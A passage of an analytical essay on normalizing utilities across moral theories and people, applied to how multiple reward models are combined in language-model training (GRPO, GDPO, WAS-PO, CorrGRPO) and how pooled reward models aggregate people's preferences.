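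*Moral Uncertainty* suggests dividing one's confidence between the two ways of matching. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie, and has a small credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. With the book's numbers, if saving lives counts at the same level as lying, the rescue has a value of 99 and the lie has a value of -1. So Doug should lie if his credence in that way of matching is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. This approach doesn't carry over easily to Ana and Ben, because someone would have to choose how much weight to give each way of matching their utilities.

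The book also considers treating absolutism as only a ranking. In an example from *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, a ranking can place giving $4,999 to a malaria charity below giving $5,000, and bombing a school below both. But it can't express that the first difference is small and the second enormous, which the paper considers absurd.

The table summarizes which methods still work:

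| Situation | Range | Variance | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only resources limit utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit that no policy reaches | Yes, using the limit | Yes | Sometimes only approximately |
| Finite utilities with no limit | No | If extremes are rare enough | No |
| A policy with infinite expected utility | No | Only if it has zero probability | No |
| Lexical priority | One level at a time | One level at a time | One level at a time |

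### The near-absolutist

Very large utilities can cause problems even when they are finite. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes a decision-maker who has 99.9999% confidence in utilitarianism and 0.0001% in a near-absolutist theory, on which you may lie only for a benefit as great as saving 10^100 lives. If the two theories agree about the value of a life, the expected harm of a lie is equivalent to losing 10^94 lives, so the decision-maker shouldn't lie even to save everyone on Earth. The paper calls this perverse and proposes normalization as a remedy.

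How well the remedy works depends on the available options. Suppose they can save anywhere from zero to ten billion lives, with or without a lie. On the near-absolutist theory, almost the whole range of utility comes from the difference between lying and not lying. After range normalization, a lie lowers utility by 1 on that theory's scale, and saving a life adds one ten-billionth on the utilitarian scale. Weighting these values by the credences implies that the decision-maker may lie to save more than 10,000 lives. With variance normalization, if half the options involve lying and the standard deviation of lives saved is 1,000, the decision-maker may lie to save one life.

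But suppose the options include saving 10^100 lives. Both theories then have enormous ranges, and after range normalization a lie has to save 5 × 10^93 lives, about half as many as without normalization. So range normalization keeps the near-absolutist theory from dominating only because nobody can save 10^100 lives.

Normalization is also insensitive to how extreme the theory is. With at most ten billion lives at stake, the threshold would still be 10,000 if the theory permitted lying to save 10^20 lives instead of 10^100. Baker objects to this insensitivity more generally. Suppose you are torn between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a creed based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that advises taking it easy. Normalization gives the two views equal influence, but Baker thinks you should spend far more on helping others than on bowling, because much more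 is at stake if Singer is right.

I think the complaint succeeds for moral theories. Utilitarianism and the near-absolutist theory both value lives, so the weight that the near-absolutist theory gives a lie relative to lives is part of what it claims, and normalization overrides that weight. *Statistical normalization methods* has three authors, who disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. The paper's case is stronger when it presents normalization as a way to limit a theory's influence.

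The complaint has less force when we compare people. If Ben would rather let 10^100 people die than have the AI lie to him, that is an exchange rate within his own preferences, and normalization preserves it. His score drops almost to 0 if the AI lies and barely moves if it saves a life. But normalization doesn't imply that he minds a lie 10^100 times as much as Ana minds a death, and his choices are no evidence that he does. His extreme view also leaves him with almost no say over anything else.

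### Bounding or truncating the scale

One response to all these problems is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose Ana's utility is 1 − e^(−x/10^12), which can never exceed 1. Infinite utilities are now impossible, but her utility still rises in almost a straight line over the first million units. If we scale it by the most she can feasibly get, the result depends on N just as before. If we use her limit of 1 instead, 100 units raise her score by only 10^−10. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that theories that limit the value of the whole universe are, in practice, almost indistinguishable from unlimited ones, because humanity can change so little of the total.

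Bounds also lead to strange choices. If things are already close to the lower bound, making them much worse hardly lowers the utility. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that one might then accept a coin toss between adding a vast amount of suffering and gaining just enough good to offset the existing suffering.

Baker adds that we can't be certain every unbounded theory is false, citing Bradley Monton's argument that an additional orphan's well-being matters as much as that of the orphans already considered. There is a simpler objection to imposing a limit on a person's utility. Whether Ana's utility has a limit depends on which gambles she would accept, so a developer who imposes one changes her preferences instead of just rescaling her utilities.

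Truncation changes the anchor but not people's utilities. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a "best feasible future" as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over futures. A percentile is finite even if utility has no limit, but somebody has to choose which percentile to use. Suppose the share of policies worth more than x to Ana is 1/x², while Ben's utilities follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Moving the top of the scale from the 99th to the 99.99th percentile raises it from 10 to 100 for Ana and from 7.3 to 8.7 for Ben. If the bottom is 0 for both, her weight relative to his falls by a factor of more than 8.

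Even with the percentile settled, the other anchor matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill divide their credence equally between three utilitarian theories and set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1:

| | No bounds | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future limited to our solar system | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

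A cautious plan offers a 90% chance of the solar-system future and a 5% chance each of the best feasible future and extinction. An ambitious plan offers a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If dystopia means the worst feasible future, averaging the numbers without normalizing them gives the cautious plan 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. Range normalization reverses the order, giving the cautious plan 0.14 and the ambitious one 0.17. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that variance normalization slightly favors the cautious plan. When they instead match pairs of theories at points where the two seem to agree, the ambitious plan is far ahead.

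### Penalties and growing sets of options

Penalizing policies that depart from a reference policy, as developers do with language models, might also keep the ideal finite, but only if the reference policy very rarely chooses extreme options. Suppose it chooses option n with probability 1/2^n. If option n is worth n to Ana, her penalized ideal is finite only when the penalty's strength, β, is above 1.44. If option n is worth 1.2^n, her variance is 0.32, so variance normalization still works, but her penalized ideal is infinite for every β. This is because the AI can move a little probability to a very large n, and the gain grows exponentially with n while the penalty grows roughly in proportion to n.

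If we instead calculate the agreement for larger and larger sets of options and take the limit, the result may not be sensible. In the division of N units, Ana's share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution slowly approaches 100% as N grows, so in the limit she gets everything and Ben gets nothing. Yet for every finite N, the two people get the same fraction of their ideals, and that fraction also approaches 100%.

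There may be no limit. Suppose the AI must choose among P, Q and R now, but expects new opportunities that will multiply Ana's ideal by ten, then Ben's, then Ana's again, and so on. If we rescale after each step, relative utilitarianism picks R, then Q, then R again. If Ben's opportunities come first, it alternates between P and Q.

### A dollar or a basket of goods

Scaling utilities by a local unit doesn't require a best or worst outcome. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed the dollar as a common unit, but thought that a broad basket of resources, such as a small slice of everything one owns, would work better for people who don't care about money. The commenter was less worried about parties with nothing to gain from resources, since they would probably not ask for any. But a person who wants no resources may still want to stop the AI from building a hospital.

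The same commenter noticed a more serious flaw. The method ranks the current division as best, whatever that division is. Suppose Ben currently has b of the N units. Another unit is worth 1/(1 + b) to him and 1 to Ana, so we multiply his utilities by 1 + b to make them equal. After this rescaling, moving a unit in either direction lowers the total utility.

If one side has more people, the method can take everything from the smaller side. Suppose the units pay for public projects, and two people share Ana's preferences while one has Ben's. Each time we recalculate the scales, the best value of 1 + b halves. If Ben's project starts with 50 units, it has none after six rounds. As its funding falls, another unit becomes more valuable to him, so the method shrinks his scale and the project loses more funding.

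We could stop this by fixing the unit once, but the result would then depend on where we fix it. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes Jacob Ross's proposal to find two options whose difference in value two theories agree on, and to use that difference as the unit. *Moral Uncertainty* tests a similar idea on utilitarianism and a priority theory, which gives priority to the worse off by taking the square root of each person's years of life. In its example, a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. Both theories agree that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so we might assume that saving one has the same value on both theories. One unit on the priority theory then equals 9 units on the utilitarian one if the women are 16, but about 16.5 if they are 64.

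The commenter also suggested giving each party some of the resources now and leaving the rest of the negotiation until people better understand how to conduct it. Ana and Ben could take 50 units each today without guessing how many more will come. That isn't possible when the AI faces a decision it can't divide or undo.

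## Normalizing several reward models in AI training

Developers who train language models often score each answer with several reward models or automatic checks, such as for correctness, length and tone, and must combine the scores into one number. The scores have arbitrary scales for much the same reason that utilities do.

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers that people have compared. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone prefers answer y to answer y′ is

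1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

where r is the reward. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every reward fits the comparisons equally well. The formula also sets the unit, because a gap of 1 means that people choose the better answer about 73% of the time. A reward gap therefore measures how reliably people choose, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. If 99% of people prefer an answer without a typo, the gap is 4.6. If 60% prefer one piece of medical advice to another, it is only 0.4.

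Automatic checks score outputs on whatever scale their designer picked. In the tool-calling experiments below, a format check gives 0 or 1, and a correctness check gives any score from −3 to 3.

### Four ways to combine the scores

If developers add the raw scores, the reward with the largest numerical range tends to dominate the total. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes this problem when one reward is a checklist item scored 0 or 1 and another is a reward model's unbounded output.

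Min–max scaling is range normalization with a sample of answers as the options, so one answer with an extreme score can change the whole scale. *APPA* (2026), which trains a model on feedback from several groups, keeps every group's reward between 0 and 1, but the groups' ranges can still differ. One group's scores could run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0.45 to 0.55.

Standardizing rewards over a dataset is variance normalization. *Quark Medical Alignment* estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation from the starting model's answers, which serve as the reference distribution, and freezes both statistics for the rest of training. The exchange rate between rewards therefore stays constant, even if the model later produces answers quite unlike those used to set it.

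The last method standardizes over the answers the model samples for a single prompt, and so sets a new scale for every prompt.

### GRPO and GDPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method from 2024, samples a group of answers to each prompt. With several rewards, developers usually add them up first and then give each answer an advantage of

(total − mean total) / standard deviation of the totals

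where the mean and standard deviation cover only that group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and larger advantages have more effect.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose standardizing each reward separately before adding. For reward k with weight w_k, they compute

A_k = (r_k − mean of r_k) / standard deviation of r_k

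A = w_1·A_1 + w_2·A_2 + … + w_n·A_n

and then standardize A over the whole training batch, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

Their main example has two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. The first answer earns nothing. The second earns either one reward or both. Leaving out the batch step, the advantages are:

| Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
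| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

Under GRPO, doubling the gap also doubles the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Liu and colleagues argue that an answer that satisfies both requirements should affect training more than an answer that satisfies only one.

In this example, both methods favor the second answer either way, so they differ only in how much the model learns from one prompt compared with another. GDPO can also change which answer training favors. Suppose that of four answers, one earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and the last earns neither. GRPO treats the first three alike because their totals are all 1. GDPO gives 0.63 to the answer that earned the rarer reward, 0.37 to each of the next two, and −1.37 to the last.

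Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply GDPO to image captions in *BalCapRL*. They prove that GRPO can't distinguish answers with the same total reward, even when the rewards vary continuously, and regard this as a loss of information. But if the developer really wants the highest total, answers with equal totals are equally good and don't need to be distinguished. GDPO separates them by changing the weights, though not in every case. Liu and colleagues claim an advantage for GDPO when three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, but with equal weights the two standardized rewards cancel exactly and every answer gets zero, as under GRPO.

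### Tool calling, mathematics and coding

In the tool-calling test, Liu and colleagues trained two small models to call software functions in a required format, sampling four answers per question. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised the smaller model's accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and its correct formatting rate from 76.3% to 80.7%. The larger model gained 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct formatting. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also makes totals of 1 and 2 distinguishable, but the smaller model trained this way never learned the format.

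The mathematics test rewarded answers for being correct and for being at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) long. The table shows results on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition.

| Model | Measure | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
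| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO here on both measures, but all three models solved fewer AIME problems than before training. Across five sets of mathematics problems and three models, GDPO kept answers shorter in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one, so the accuracy results do not support the paper's claim that it wins consistently.

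Equalizing the variance of two rewards doesn't make them equally easy to earn. The models learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, and their correctness fell at first. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often answers ran too long. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this change, GDPO raised the 7B model's AIME score to 57.7%, above its starting score, although 12.3% of its answers were then too long.

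GDPO passed more test cases than GRPO on all four coding benchmarks when the rewards were for passing tests and for short, correct programs. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that ran without errors, the two methods had almost the same pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers on every benchmark.

### The current model sets the exchange rate

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, work out what GDPO is maximizing. If we hold the standard deviations fixed, its expected update on a prompt is the same as for a weighted sum of the raw rewards, in which reward k has weight

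w_k / σ_k

and σ_k is its standard deviation among the answers to that prompt. GDPO is therefore a form of narrow variance normalization, in which each prompt is a separate menu and the current model is the reference distribution.

A reward that barely varies can gain an enormous weight. Suppose the model samples three answers:

| | Accuracy | Length reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
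| First answer | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Second answer | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 1.15 |
| Third answer | 0.0 | 0.70 | −1.01 | −1.58 |

The standard deviation is 0.5 for accuracy and about 0.006 for length, so a unit of the length reward counts 87 times as much as a unit of accuracy. GDPO favors the second answer because its length reward is 0.01 higher, even though it is only half as accurate as the first. If all three answers had the same length reward, GDPO would favor the first.

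Checks scored only 0 or 1 can't produce such large weights. With 16 answers, a check that only one of them passes counts about twice as much as one that half of them pass. Continuous scores, such as those from most reward models, are more vulnerable. Ye and colleagues use continuous caption rewards and still report better results with GDPO than with GRPO, so the danger doesn't always outweigh the benefits.

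Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves this for GRPO with a single reward. If the reward's variance on a prompt falls by a factor of 100 while the noise stays the same, the minimum squared error in the update grows by a factor of 100.

The exchange rate between reward models depends on which answers are sampled. Suppose two reward models stand for Ana and Ben, and the model being trained samples 16 answers, of which five are P, five are Q and six are R. A unit of Ben's reward then counts 1.01 times as much as a unit of Ana's, and Q gets the highest advantage. Now suppose one of the six Rs is instead Z, worth 0 to Ana and −40 to Ben. A unit of Ben's reward then counts only 0.36 times as much as a unit of Ana's, and P gets the highest advantage. The same model could produce either group of answers for the same prompt.

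As training makes Z rarer, more groups favor Q, so the trade-off between Ana and Ben shifts even though neither reward model has changed. With only two answers per prompt and equal weights, GDPO amounts to a majority vote among the rewards, which can produce the cycles described earlier.

### When rewards overlap

GDPO normalizes each reward separately and ignores correlations between them. Suppose standardized accuracy and format rewards have weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The weighted sum's covariance with accuracy is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, and its covariance with format is 0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.3. The sum follows format almost as closely as it follows accuracy, despite the two-to-one weights, because it counts their shared variation in both rewards.

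Such overlap is common because developers often give secondary rewards only to correct answers, as Liu and colleagues did with their length reward. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for it with a method called WAS-PO. It first "whitens" the standardized rewards, replacing them with uncorrelated components that each stay as close as possible to one of the originals. It then applies the weights to those components.

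Whitening can make the model avoid something it was supposed to do. With two rewards, weights a > b and correlation ρ, we can split the weights into an average part, (a + b)/2 for each reward, and a difference part, plus or minus (a − b)/2. Whitening divides the average part by √(1 + ρ) and the difference part by √(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 1, the difference part grows without limit. The weight on the second reward becomes negative when

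(a − b) / √(1 − ρ) > (a + b) / √(1 + ρ)

which simplifies to

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens above a correlation of 0.55. At 0.98, the weights after whitening are 2.94 and −2.01.

Olaleye and colleagues observed such a reversal when they trained a small model on school mathematics problems. The format reward went to answers that were correct and also stated the result in a set form, so its correlation with accuracy was about 0.98 early in training. Answers that were correct but badly formatted got the largest advantages, and the model learned to produce them. Its average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while its accuracy kept rising. Both the format reward and accuracy rose under GDPO.

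WAS-PO did better on tool calling when there were three or four rewards, but only during training. The table gives the average weighted reward during training, followed by accuracy on held-out problems.

| Number of rewards | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986, 0.479 | 0.985, 0.474 | 0.970, 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.013, 0.397 | 1.089, 0.446 | 1.130, 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.116, 0.519 | 1.257, 0.516 | 1.306, 0.486 |

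With three rewards, WAS-PO earned a higher total reward than GDPO during training in all seven runs, but its held-out accuracy was slightly lower. With four rewards, it earned a higher total in all three runs but did worse on held-out problems in the two runs the researchers checked. The extra rewards mostly repeated the requirement that the answer be at least partly correct, so a higher total wasn't strong evidence of a better model. WAS-PO also standardizes over the batch instead of the prompt, and Olaleye and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the two changes in the runs with three or four rewards. They don't recommend the method for improving held-out accuracy.

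GDPO's results in the table are also less impressive than those in its own paper. GRPO matched or beat GDPO on held-out problems with both two and four rewards, though these runs used small batches and a different test.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, change the denominator instead. They keep GRPO's total and define the advantage as

(total − mean total) / √(sum of the correlations between all pairs of rewards)

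where the sum includes each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. Their concern is that a reward with a large scale dominates GRPO's denominator. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for about 91% of the variance of the total.

But the numerator still contains the raw rewards. Within any one prompt, CorrGRPO's advantages are GRPO's advantages multiplied by a positive number, so the two methods always favor the same answer. If we multiply Ben's rewards by 10, both methods favor R. CorrGRPO changes only how much the model learns from one prompt compared with another, and doesn't put the rewards on a common scale.

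Models of four sizes trained on programming problems with CorrGRPO still averaged 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher across four benchmarks than with GRPO, and 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than with GDPO. CorrGRPO also beat GRPO on complete tool calls for all three models tested, though one gain of four points came from about three examples in a small test set. Yet it doesn't make the distinction that motivated GDPO. It gives advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 both for totals of 0 and 1 and for totals of 0 and 2, because the denominator doubles when both rewards rise together. Telling those two cases apart therefore can't be essential to good results, at least in coding.

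### When each reward stands for a person

If format and accuracy measure nearly the same thing, counting both is arguably a mistake. That concern doesn't apply when the rewards represent people, because giving Ana and Cleo each a say means counting any preference they share once for each of them.

Whitening would reduce the combined influence of people who agree. Suppose n people have equal weights and nearly identical rewards, which are unrelated to anyone else's. Whitening divides each person's weight by about √n, so together they count as about √n people. A hundred people who agree would have about as much influence as ten whose rewards are unrelated to one another. If the weights are unequal, the model could even learn to do the opposite of what one person wants because someone with more weight wants the same thing.

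Standardizing each prompt separately is also harder to defend when the rewards represent people's preferences, for the same reason as in the earlier choice between two hospitals. If Ana asks about her medication and Ben slightly prefers a formal tone, GDPO would give his preference about as much influence as hers. Standardizing over a dataset would give Ben little influence on this prompt and more on prompts he cares about.

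Some recent methods do keep separate statistics for each user or group. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, divide users into groups with similar preferences and compute the advantage as

(reward − group's past mean) / group's past standard deviation

They worry that some preferences are harder to satisfy than others. If one group's average reward is 0.8 and another's is 0.3, an answer that scores 0.5 is poor for the first group and good for the second. In a test of predicting which of four films a user would watch next, their method was right 65.8% of the time, against 63.8% for GRPO.

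Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *From Correctness to Preference*. They standardize general quality over the answers to one prompt, but divide each user's personal reward by the standard deviation of that user's past rewards, estimated with a running average that gives recent rewards more weight.

Both methods produce a different answer for each user, so Ana and Ben don't have to compromise. The scales affect how much the model learns from each person's feedback, but they don't determine whose favorite answer everyone gets. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three aims of this kind of work: covering the range of views people hold, following a specified viewpoint, and matching how common each view is. A model can pursue all three without adding up people's utilities. A common scale is needed again when one answer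 has to serve everybody, such as a rule for what the model will refuse to do.

Someone also has to decide which groups count. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses these figures still correctly predicts that half of all people choose A, but it is badly wrong about both groups.

Standardizing a group's average reward creates another problem, because disagreement within a group shrinks the variance of its average. Suppose all 100 people in one group prefer Y to X, while another group of 100 prefers X by 60 to 40. Everyone's preference is equally strong. If we add up individuals, Y wins by 140 to 60. If we average within each group and then standardize, dividing by the second group's smaller standard deviation cancels out the effect of its disagreement, and the two groups tie.

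Describing rewards as parties to a negotiation doesn't settle how to compare them. In *Beyond Compromise*, the players are qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. When an answer is bad for one player but the others' weighted advantages add up to a surplus S, the method multiplies the loser's objection by

2 / (1 + e^(S/τ))

where τ controls how lenient it is. With S = 2 and τ = 1, the objection counts for 24% of its normal weight. If we multiply the other players' rewards by 10 without standardizing them again, S becomes 20 and the objection practically disappears. Temporarily ignoring humor in order to find a better model later seems harmless. If the player were Ben, he could reasonably ask why a large enough gain to others should silence his objection, especially when the size of that gain depends on the units.

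### One reward model for everyone

Many developers train a single reward model on everyone's comparisons, so they never combine separate rewards for each person. This still weighs people against one another, though nobody chooses the weights explicitly.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such a reward model behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule. With unlimited data and enough flexibility to give every answer its own score, the model ranks answers by their average chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative.

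If Ana and Ben always choose the answer they prefer, they disagree on every pair among P, Q and R. The pooled reward model therefore gives all three the same reward, even though Q is a good compromise. If they sometimes choose the answer they like less, and do so more often when the gap is small, Q gets a slightly higher reward than P and R, because how often they make these choices reflects how strong their preferences are.

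Near-duplicates can also change the result, as they can under variance normalization. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y, and we add Y′, a slightly worse paraphrase of Y that everyone ranks just below it. X still wins 60% of its comparisons. But Y now beats X 40% of the time and Y′ every time, an average of 70%, so Y gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, which requires defining how close two answers are.

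Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that pooling tends to underweight people with strong preferences. In a simplified setting, each person's influence is proportional to the average variance of their choices, which is close to zero for someone who nearly always chooses the same way. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 10. On average, people lose 2.3. But the first group chooses the option 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so the option wins about 51% of all comparisons and the reward model favors it, however much the 30% lose.

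Their alternative, the sign estimator, fits only which answer in each pair most people choose, not the size of the majority. It recovers the correct ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation based on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But in the example with the 70% and the 30%, where utilities are not symmetric, most choices still favor the option, so the sign estimator would make the same mistake.

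To make average utility meaningful, Aouad and colleagues assume that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise. This assumption sets the unit of each person's utility, much as Edgeworth's just perceivable increment was meant to. As a result, someone who chooses carefully will seem to have more at stake than someone who cares just as much but chooses carelessly.

Other results assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Halpern and colleagues report work by Gölz and others on distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by what the chosen policy achieves, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. Suppose people prefer the better of two answers with probability

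1 / (1 + e^(−η × gap))

where a larger η means more consistent choices. When η is large, the worst-case distortion of the pooled reward model, trained without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, is at least about η and at most proportional to η². If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below η/2. A method called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mixture, achieves that limit.

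These guarantees depend on utilities staying between 0 and 1, which caps how much anyone can lose. Without a cap, the 30% in the earlier example could lose any amount. This assumption is weaker than range normalization, since it doesn't require everyone's utilities to reach both 0 and 1. But it still rules out one person having a thousand times as much at stake as another person whose utilities span the whole scale.

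Developers can't infer anyone's best outcome, worst outcome or variance from a single comparison per person. They can't even tell whether a population is indifferent or evenly split between strong, opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the kinds of preferences in a population and how common each is, if the preferences have a fairly simple structure. Developers who want to normalize people's utilities therefore need to record which judgments came from the same person, which standard reward modeling ignores.
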